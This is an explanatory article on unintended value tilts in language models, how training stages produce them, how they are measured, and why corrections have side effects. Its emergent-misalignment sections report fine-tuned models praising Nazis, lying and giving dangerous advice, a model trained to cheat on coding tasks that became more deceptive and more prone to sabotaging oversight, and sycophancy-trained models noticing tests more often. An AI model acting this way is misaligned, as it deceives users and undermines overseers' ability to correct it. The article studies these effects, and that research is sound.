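# Removing unintended value tilts from large language models, and the side effects of trying

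## What is an unintended value tilt, and what would a clean removal be?

Large language models learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, and companies then train them further to behave as assistants. The resulting models have leanings. Developers choose some of these, such as a refusal to help with bomb-making, but others are unintended, such as a slant towards one political camp, excessive agreement with the user, or harsher treatment of one group of people than of another. A developer who finds an unintended leaning will usually want to remove it. However, all of a model's behaviour comes from one shared set of numbers, so a change aimed at one leaning may shift something else. Developers need to define a clean removal before they can check for such side effects.

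### How developers build a model

A new model begins as a network whose internal numbers, its weights, are random. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting text. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes pretraining as by far the largest stage and the one in which a model gains most of its general capabilities. The result is a base model, which is fluent and knows a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls all later training post-training.

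Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. According to *Controllable AI*, SFT adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

Preference optimisation comes next. Here the training data are pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer marked as better. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out the main ways of using such pairs. In the older method the developer first trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score that reflects the human judgments. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and minimises this quantity for each pair:

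$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first fraction compares how likely the preferred answer is under the model in training ($\pi_\theta$) with how likely it was under the starting model ($\pi_{ref}$), and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but the formula doesn't include the reason it was preferred. If the preferred answers in the data also happen to be more flattering, training pushes the model towards flattery too, even if nobody intended it.

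Finally, a company can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt update that asks Claude, the company's chatbot, to be politically even-handed. Anthropic found that such instructions can make a substantial difference, though it says they are not foolproof.

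A developer can intervene at any of these points by choosing different pretraining text, rewriting the SFT examples, changing the preference pairs or the reward model, or editing the system prompt. The developer can also leave all of these unchanged and adjust internal activations while the model runs (activation steering). Pretraining is the largest stage to repeat, so developers have good reason to try a later correction first.

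### What counts as a tilt

A value tilt is a systematic leaning in what a model favours, recommends or does, which its developers did not intend.

Bhatia and colleagues tie the word "value" to the kind of question a model is answering. "What is the current immigration rate?" calls for recall, and a model that gets it wrong has made a factual error. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgment about what ought to happen. No number can settle that question, so a model that consistently takes one side is showing a value. The word, as used here, implies nothing about beliefs or feelings.

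"Time after time" matters because a single answer is weak evidence. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 political topics, some for, some against and some neutral. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell on the line between its own for and against passages. About 88% of the variation in those positions was between differently worded requests to the same model, in the same language, on the same topic.

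A verbal habit, such as overusing a pet word, is not a tilt, because it changes how an answer sounds but not the recommendation. The border is fuzzy, though. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text, ranging from honesty and fairness to humour and curiosity, and some of these look more like style. A workable test is whether the habit changes what the user learns or decides. For example, a model that opens every reply with a compliment has a verbal habit, but if it also leaves out warranted criticism to keep the mood pleasant, it has a tilt.

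Only the developer's intention separates a tilt from an intended value, so the same behaviour can be either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces an example from the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that first insists on ethical justification violates the Spec, but another company could want that answer, and in its model the same reply would reflect an intended value.

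### Unintended by what standard?

Calling a tilt unintended requires a standard to compare the model with, and the most literal one is the developer's written specification. OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. But it also writes that when training teaches something inconsistent with the specification, it will work to adjust either the behaviour or the specification. A tilt can therefore stop counting as unintended without any change to the model. It is reasonable for a company to revise what it wants this way, but users who objected to the behaviour would still encounter it.

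Another standard is equal treatment of opposing political perspectives. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives and checked whether both requests in each pair got help of similar depth and quality. Two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

Another approach is to ask the public. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and Luo (2026) count an answer as neutral when people on both sides of an issue approve of it. With 7,434 participants, they found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while Grok's do not. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors also found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

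So Claude does well on equal treatment, but the public still sees it as leaning liberal. OpenAI's figures look even further from the public's view. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, judged by standards drawn from OpenAI's own Spec. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counted all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while Stray and colleagues took their prompts from politically charged questions on Reddit. The rest comes from a difference in standards. Two essays can be equally long, careful and well sourced, and one side's readers may still like theirs less. A developer who sets out to remove a tilt has to pick a standard first, because a correction that succeeds by one standard may fail by another.

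### Two ways to measure a tilt

The simplest method is forced choice, in which the researcher repeatedly makes the model pick between two options and counts how often it picks each. Counting needs no interpretation, and with enough choices researchers can fit a utility model, a numerical scale of how much the model favours each outcome.

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference it lacks. When *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons between values, the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a left lean measured by political quizzes may come from their format, which rules out balanced answers. However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely shifted results by more than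 5 percentage points, and that the models' remaining definite answers closely matched their forced ones. Forced choice probably exaggerates the strength of a preference more often than it gets the direction wrong, but the evidence for that comes from tests of social bias and may not apply to every kind of value.

The alternative is to ask the model ordinary questions and let it answer freely, which is much closer to how people use chatbots. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the answers. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, collected five answers to each of 550 questions and had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

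Its weakness is that the score depends on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as judge, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but had not done what the user requested. Claude marked such pairs down. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges grade the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, so one judge found about five times as many lopsided pairs as another. The three agreed on which topics were worst and on the direction of the lean. Judge scores are therefore more reliable for comparing a model before and after a correction, with the same judge both times, than for declaring a model unbiased.

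It helps to use both open-ended and forced-choice questions, because open answers alone can miss differences between models. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. In conversations about public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Under forced choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the same questions and Sonnet on 4%.

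### A worked example

In an invented example, a charity uses a model to choose between funding proposals. Its staff write 1,000 pairs of proposals for equally good projects, one in a city and one in the countryside, and the model recommends the city project 700 times. Nobody intended the model to favor cities. The developer applies a correction and repeats the test, and the model now recommends the city project 500 times.

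Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, use a score that fits this case: the answers that match one side, divided by the answers that match either side. A score of 0.5 means equal alignment, and the correction has moved the model from 0.7 to 0.5. Chance is not a serious worry with 1,000 pairs, since a perfectly balanced model would land between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. (With 100 pairs the range would be 40% to 60%, and the result would mean much less.)

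Yet very different models can produce that 50%. In the table, all numbers are invented and both corrections pass the original test.

| What the charity measures | Before | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the city project, equal pairs | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, city project listed first / second | 70% / 70% | 50% / 50% | 95% / 5% |
| The same, in English / in Spanish | 70% / 70% | 50% / 50% | 35% / 65% |
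| Picks the better project when one is clearly better | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Points out a serious flaw in a proposal | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Picks the city project after later training on an unrelated task | 70% | 50% | 66% |

Correction 2 mostly taught the model to pick whichever option is listed first. It also reversed the tilt in English while leaving most of it in Spanish, damaged the model's ability to judge projects, and made it less candid. The next round of training then brought most of the tilt back.

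A removal is clean if the tilt is gone in every relevant context, nothing else important has changed, and the result lasts.

"Every relevant context" is a demanding standard because a tilt can vary with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices between countries as part of different tasks, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. Changing the task shifted the choices far more than paraphrasing did. On subjective questions, such as which country has "better vibes", the gap between the average ranks of richer northern and poorer southern countries changed by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15. When asked the question without a task, as researchers usually ask it, all five models favoured northern countries more than they did on average across the different tasks.

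Language matters too. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute 62% of the systematic variation in their models' neutral point to the language of the prompt and 12% to the choice of model. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so a developer could not fix it with one adjustment per language. (All the models received the same translations, so some of the effect may come from the wording of those.)

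A tilt can also appear in one kind of request and not in another. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength when asked, so a developer who tested only that would have found nothing to correct. But when a user described a decision and mentioned a leaning, the models one-sidedly criticised that leaning 46% of the time if it clashed with the side the model chose when forced to pick, and 16% of the time if it matched.

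Checking that nothing else important has changed requires a list of things to measure, drawn up beforehand. Arora and colleagues offer a decent template. After training a value into a model, they measured its other values, refusals of unsafe requests, use of human-like language and question answering. Bhatia and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no loss of ability. Such tests would catch general damage, but they could easily miss the charity's problem, a model that has become worse at comparing proposals. Some other changes are welcome, since a model that stops flattering users about their poems should also stop flattering them about their business plans.

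A model's final score is a poor guide to whether a removal will last. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had all ended up favouring Republican answers to survey questions. Some had leaned that way since the first stage of post-training, while others had been neutral then and acquired the preference later. An intervention called Override, which leaves the weights unchanged, flipped 2% of answers in the versions with the early preference, 10% in those with the late one, and 58% in versions that had been neutral throughout. The researchers had put these preferences in on purpose, so the figures may not carry over to a tilt that a model picked up by accident. Still, the charity's developer wants the model to stay neutral, and the neutral models in this experiment flipped most easily.

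## Why would correcting one disposition change others?

In the charity example, Correction 2 evened out the choice between city and countryside, but it also made the model less likely to point out a serious flaw in a proposal. Researchers call this kind of link between behaviours entanglement. One explanation they give is that all of a model's behaviours share the same weights. Another is that the model learned from text in which certain traits appear together because they occur together in people.

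### Shared weights

Any behaviour with a numerical score, such as how often the model picks the city project, has a gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives how fast the score rises as that weight increases. Taken together, the numbers point in the direction in which the score rises fastest. To reduce tilt A, a developer moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against A's gradient, $g_A$. Some other behaviour B, with gradient $g_B$, then changes by roughly

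$$\Delta B \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. B stays the same only if the sum is zero, meaning the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles). If the sum is positive, B falls along with A, and if it is negative, B rises.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the same rule for how training on one example changes a model's error on another. They tested it on a network with only 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978, but the test covered single training steps rather than a whole training run.

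Now imagine a model with just two weights. Let A be the charity's city tilt, with gradient (1, 0), and let B be the model's readiness to point out flaws, with gradient (0.3, 0.954). Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.954 = 0.3. A step of 0.20 against A lowers the tilt from 0.70 to 0.50, as the charity wanted. It also lowers B by 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06, say from 0.80 to 0.74. (A step this large isn't really small, but the example treats the rule as exact.)

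The developer can avoid this by projection, which means subtracting from A's gradient the part that lies along B's:

$$(1, 0) - 0.3 \times (0.3, 0.954) \approx (0.91, -0.286)$$

This new direction has an inner product of zero with B's gradient, so moving along it doesn't change B. It is no longer the steepest direction for A, so the step has to be about 0.21 long instead of 0.20. This increase is small, but it would be larger if the gradients of A and B overlapped more. With an inner product of 0.9 between them, the step would be about 0.46 long, and if they were identical, no step could change A without changing B.

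### What projection leaves unprotected

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) used this projection for networks that learn several tasks at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied it to the safety training of language models. They used DPO to make a Qwen model with 7 billion weights safer, and its score on SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions, fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. When they projected out a direction computed from examples of helpfulness, the score was still only 1.94%. A direction computed from examples of truthfulness brought it back to 3.17%. Projection protected the quality the researchers had chosen examples of, but did little for a related one. The charity's developer would have had to identify flaw-spotting in advance as something to protect.

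The rule is also only an approximation, because gradients change as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues protected both helpfulness and truthfulness and recomputed the directions every five steps, the SimpleQA score was 3.35%. When they computed the directions only once, it was 1.50%, no better than with no protection.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of this drift. If training starts at weights $\theta^*$, follows the gradient $g$ of its own objective and runs for a time $t$, the weights move by

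$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + \dots$$

The first term is the straight-line step, and the second is the bend caused by the gradient changing along the way. Even if the straight-line step avoids every direction that matters for safety, the bend can move the model along one. The drift in that direction then grows with $t^2$ and the damage with the square of the drift, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This applies early in training, and only if the bend has a component in a direction that matters for safety. Springer and colleagues assume that it does, because they think computing the curvature takes too much computation for large models.

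Some evidence indicates that the simple rule holds up better than this suggests. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model changes the size of the inner products between examples' gradients but mostly keeps their pattern. Gradients measured at the start of fine-tuning may therefore predict reasonably well which behaviours will change, but judging by Sun and colleagues' outdated projection, they aren't precise enough to keep a behaviour from changing.

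### Training as evidence about a character

The other explanation is based on the character the model plays rather than on geometry. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to write as a huge range of characters, real and fictional, and that post-training mostly determines which of them answers the user. On this view, training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, including in ways the example doesn't show.

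Some invented numbers show how quickly this could work. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to slip a security hole into someone's code. Three examples of such code would make the odds even. But if the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, and the odds would not change. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, but Marks and colleagues describe it as shifting weight between hypotheses about the assistant.

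A correction is also evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train it to answer questions about the prompt with "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They haven't measured this, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

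### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the character explanation comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 Python coding requests. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that, on questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

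They also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code. The other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, neither set produced the effect. So extra training on code was not enough to cause it, and neither was insecure code itself. (Dubiński and colleagues have since found that models trained on the educational set do misbehave when a test prompt resembles their training.)

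The rate of bad answers depends a lot on the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Every dataset caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested options such as robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured a misalignment rate of about 45% in a smaller open model trained on bad career advice.

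One possible cause is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training and exposes behavior that the training had suppressed. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the same bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before the fine-tuning, that version misbehaved in only a few narrow areas. Afterwards it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version given the same fine-tuning, so the bad advice must have added misalignment rather than only exposing it.

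To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into millions of features. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down. Ten features strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models, where single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they found stories about villains and domination.

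This fits the character explanation well, although a single character may be too simple a description. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the strongest feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of a single feature.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations involving a character rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similar the training and test material already are in the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report some support for this simpler idea. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training requests before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two shifted afterwards.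 This is only a correlation, but it can be explained without assuming a character.

### Where the explanations differ

The two kinds of insecure code are a good test because the answers are much the same and only the request differs. The character explanation predicts the outcome before any training. The gradient rule is compatible with the outcome, since a gradient depends on the request as well as the answer, but it gives a prediction only after someone computes the gradients.

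Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, some as harmless as school maths problems and chat summaries. In every case, the models' answers to harmful requests became more harmful. Shared weights give a reason to expect this, but the character explanation doesn't, because people who do maths are no more willing than others to help with a crime.

A developer planning a correction can both compute gradients and consider what kind of character the training examples portray. Suppose the charity's developer writes examples in which the countryside project always wins, even when it is plainly worse. Computing gradients would show whether training on these examples would affect flaw-spotting, but only if flaw-spotting is on the list of dispositions to check. Considering the character raises a concern without such a list, because the examples portray an adviser who recommends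 the worse option without saying that it is worse.

The explanations may also describe the same process at different levels, with certain gradients lining up because of the characters in the pretraining text. Paulo and colleagues connect them. They scored each piece of bad career advice by how strongly it pushed the model towards harmful answers in general, using a gradient-based refinement of the inner product. Retraining the model without the highest-scoring 20% of examples cut the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, while leaving out the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. So gradients do predict which examples spread misalignment, but not precisely enough to trace it to a few of them.

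### Reasons to expect small side effects

Geometry also gives a reason for optimism, because two randomly chosen directions in a model with billions of weights are almost exactly orthogonal. Springer and colleagues calculate that if safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, only about $d/n$ of a random update's squared length falls within them, which is a tiny fraction. They reject this as a description of real training because training updates are not random, and their results with harmless datasets support this. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety had a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since random directions would also have a negative inner product half the time.

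A better reason for optimism is that models can learn behaviour that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour had spread beyond recipes, but only to prompts related to fish. Developers benefit when a fault is confined to one context, but a correction can be confined in the same way.

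Training doesn't always produce such a narrow solution, even when one exists. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, but found no version that learned the bad advice without the broader misbehaviour. They cite an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment was easier to learn than the narrow kind. Paulo and colleagues note that Soligo's team did obtain narrow misalignment by including a penalty during training.

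Emergent misalignment may also be less robust than its reputation suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that it may partly reflect quirks of datasets and tests. The classic experiments also used training data that was almost entirely bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. A developer correcting a tilt would normally train on good answers, so these experiments probably overstate the danger.

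The closest match to a value tilt is an experiment in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which trained models to agree excessively with users. Measures of misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points, so this fairly serious tilt caused little broader misalignment. But three of the four models became significantly more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which a misalignment score would not detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a low overall rate can conceal a large shift in one behaviour. For example, a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more prone to sabotaging oversight.

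## At which stage of training does a model acquire its tilts?

It makes sense to start correcting a tilt at the training stage that produced it. Most of the evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets the stances a model expresses in conversation. Pretraining also contributes, but researchers have found its share harder to measure.

### Following stances through post-training

Bhatia and colleagues post-trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saving copies at regular intervals. They asked each copy their 550 questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They define drift magnitude as the change in the average probability of one stance on a topic (support, neutral or oppose) between the start and end of a stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its highest or lowest point.

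Nobody designed either SFT dataset to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

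The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Of the examples that resembled the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. But when the researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality that the models learned was therefore refusal, which can hide strong positions, as Pradhan and colleagues found with Muse.

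Preference optimisation changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular sets of preference pairs and three methods: DPO, the older reward-model method (PPO), and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift". That is a little too strong, because on one dataset SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, although no probability for abortion moved by more than 0.13.

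They explain the small effect by noting that in most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs can't change the shared stance much. It can still change a model's manner, and sycophancy rose during preference optimisation in OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public.

To test this explanation, the researchers used pairs of answers that differed more in values. For 9,453 requests, another model wrote one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. The researchers then trained one version of each model to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. In the small Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the first version and opposition by 0.46 in the second. So DPO can change a model's values if the paired answers differ in values.

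Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO moves a model only partway when the pairs contradict what it learned in SFT. That fits immigration, but on abortion DPO raised opposition by 0.90, slightly more than it raised support in the other version. PPO barely moved the same model's stance on immigration, probably because of its penalty for straying from the starting model, since a weaker penalty allowed more drift. After SFT on Alpaca, though, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. (The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, so one set is probably a copying error.)

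Ordinary preference data therefore probably won't fix a tilt that came from SFT. In the charity example, the developer would need pairs in which one answer favours the city project and the other doesn't, and would have to choose the proportions carefully.

### Varying the order of the stages

Each stage of training starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a researcher who follows only one sequence of stages can't separate what a stage added from what it inherited. Liu and colleagues therefore compared five sequences, using SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, a reward rule scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely.

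The training data came from survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often choose different answers. Eleven versions of the data varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. In the main experiment, the data stayed balanced until the last stage, so that any preference the model showed would come from that stage.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, a model would typically give the Democratic answer to more than 70% of those questions. On other questions, the models leaned the same way but usually less strongly than the data.

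In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues started with eleven Llama models whose preferences ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and looked for a final-stage mixture that would make each one neutral. The table gives both results for Llama-3.1-8B on the party questions.

| Training path | Average amplification | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture made neutral |
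|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the second experiment) | 13.8 points | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 points | at most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 points | at most 2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 points | 4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 points | 3 |

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. The researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned a 60/40 split exactly would be scored as giving the majority answer every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most for SFT, but didn't disappear.

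For DPO, amplification also follows from the formula. Suppose a share $p$ of the pairs prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and the rest prefer answer 2. Let $d$ be the change in the log odds of answer 1 against answer 2 since the start of DPO. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

and it is lowest when

$$d = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. With 60% of the pairs on one side, $d$ is about 4.05, which multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that started with even odds would end at about 58 to 1 if training reached the minimum, which it may not in practice. With a 50/50 split, $d$ is zero, so balanced pairs don't push the model away from its starting odds.

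The second experiment supports this. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their original preference, and it removed an extreme preference only when a clear majority of the pairs favoured the other side. A second round of SFT was much easier to control. It made all eleven models neutral with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, because SFT teaches a model the mixture in the data regardless of what it preferred before.

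Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences harder to remove, although the results varied by model. When DPO came before GRPO, 8 of 11 OLMo models never reached neutrality, but all 11 reached it when the order was reversed. The difficulty probably arises because GRPO learns only from differences between the model's own answers. DPO tends to make a model confident, and if all eight of its answers to a question choose the same option, the rewards hardly differ and GRPO has little to learn from.

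These results favour correcting tilts during SFT, provided the developer balances the examples carefully. Even a 60/40 mixture could leave a noticeable tilt. However, all of this training used multiple-choice opinion questions, which make up a tiny part of a normal SFT dataset. When the models reasoned before answering, they followed the mixture and generally did not amplify it.

### The political content of the training data

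Neither study measures what pretraining contributes. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training, and Liu and colleagues' base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so their answers don't show what values the models have.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On news articles that people had already labelled, this method identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may understate how much of the data leans left.

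About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. OLMo 3's post-training data contained less political material, about 2.5%, but the ratio was higher, at 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data.

The researchers then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they measured the data's stance as the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, using 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version. The correlation was 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and its main pretraining data, and 0.96 after SFT. For Falcon it was 0.88. For Pythia, which often gave invalid answers,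 it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

Ceron and colleagues call these correlations "associative rather than causal". Each one is also imprecise because it rests on only eight issues, and Falcon's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so OLMo's stances would probably match Falcon's training data fairly well too, even though OLMo never trained on it. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the political content of the training data, train the model again and see whether its stances changed accordingly.

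*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's open model family, differ systematically in their values. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with the same source and quantity of preference data. The difference must therefore come from the base models, although the experiment doesn't identify which pretraining text was responsible. A developer who uses a reward model to correct a tilt could introduce another one from the reward model's base, even with balanced preference data.

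### Political shifts after unrelated fine-tuning

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning on text without politics can also change a model's political stances, so training data does not shape them in a simple way. They fine-tuned four small chat models on eight datasets, half of them political, and gave each version a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic score and a social score.

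The wording of the instructions can also change these scores, so the researchers used ten wordings. They ran a two-way analysis of variance to separate the effect of wording from that of fine-tuning and to test whether the two interact. Fine-tuning had a significant effect of its own on seven of the eight scores, all but Falcon's economic score. Political datasets didn't shift the scores more than other datasets did. With the wording and settings held constant, the share of answers that changed ranged from 27% in Falcon to 60% in Mistral.

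These figures include small changes, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree", and the direction was erratic. After training on film reviews, 65% of Llama's changes went left, but after training on non-political conversations, 72% went right. These changes seem to reflect an unstable questionnaire more than new values. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) similarly notes that answers to political questionnaires depend more on the prompt than on the model.

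An experiment with sports teams was just as hard to interpret. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model on about 100 examples of naming a favourite team, one with teams from the American South and the other with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both shifted in similar ways, becoming more supportive of gun rights and abortion than the original model. The models' explanations were sometimes incoherent, so part of the shift may be noise. The training may also have taught them to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

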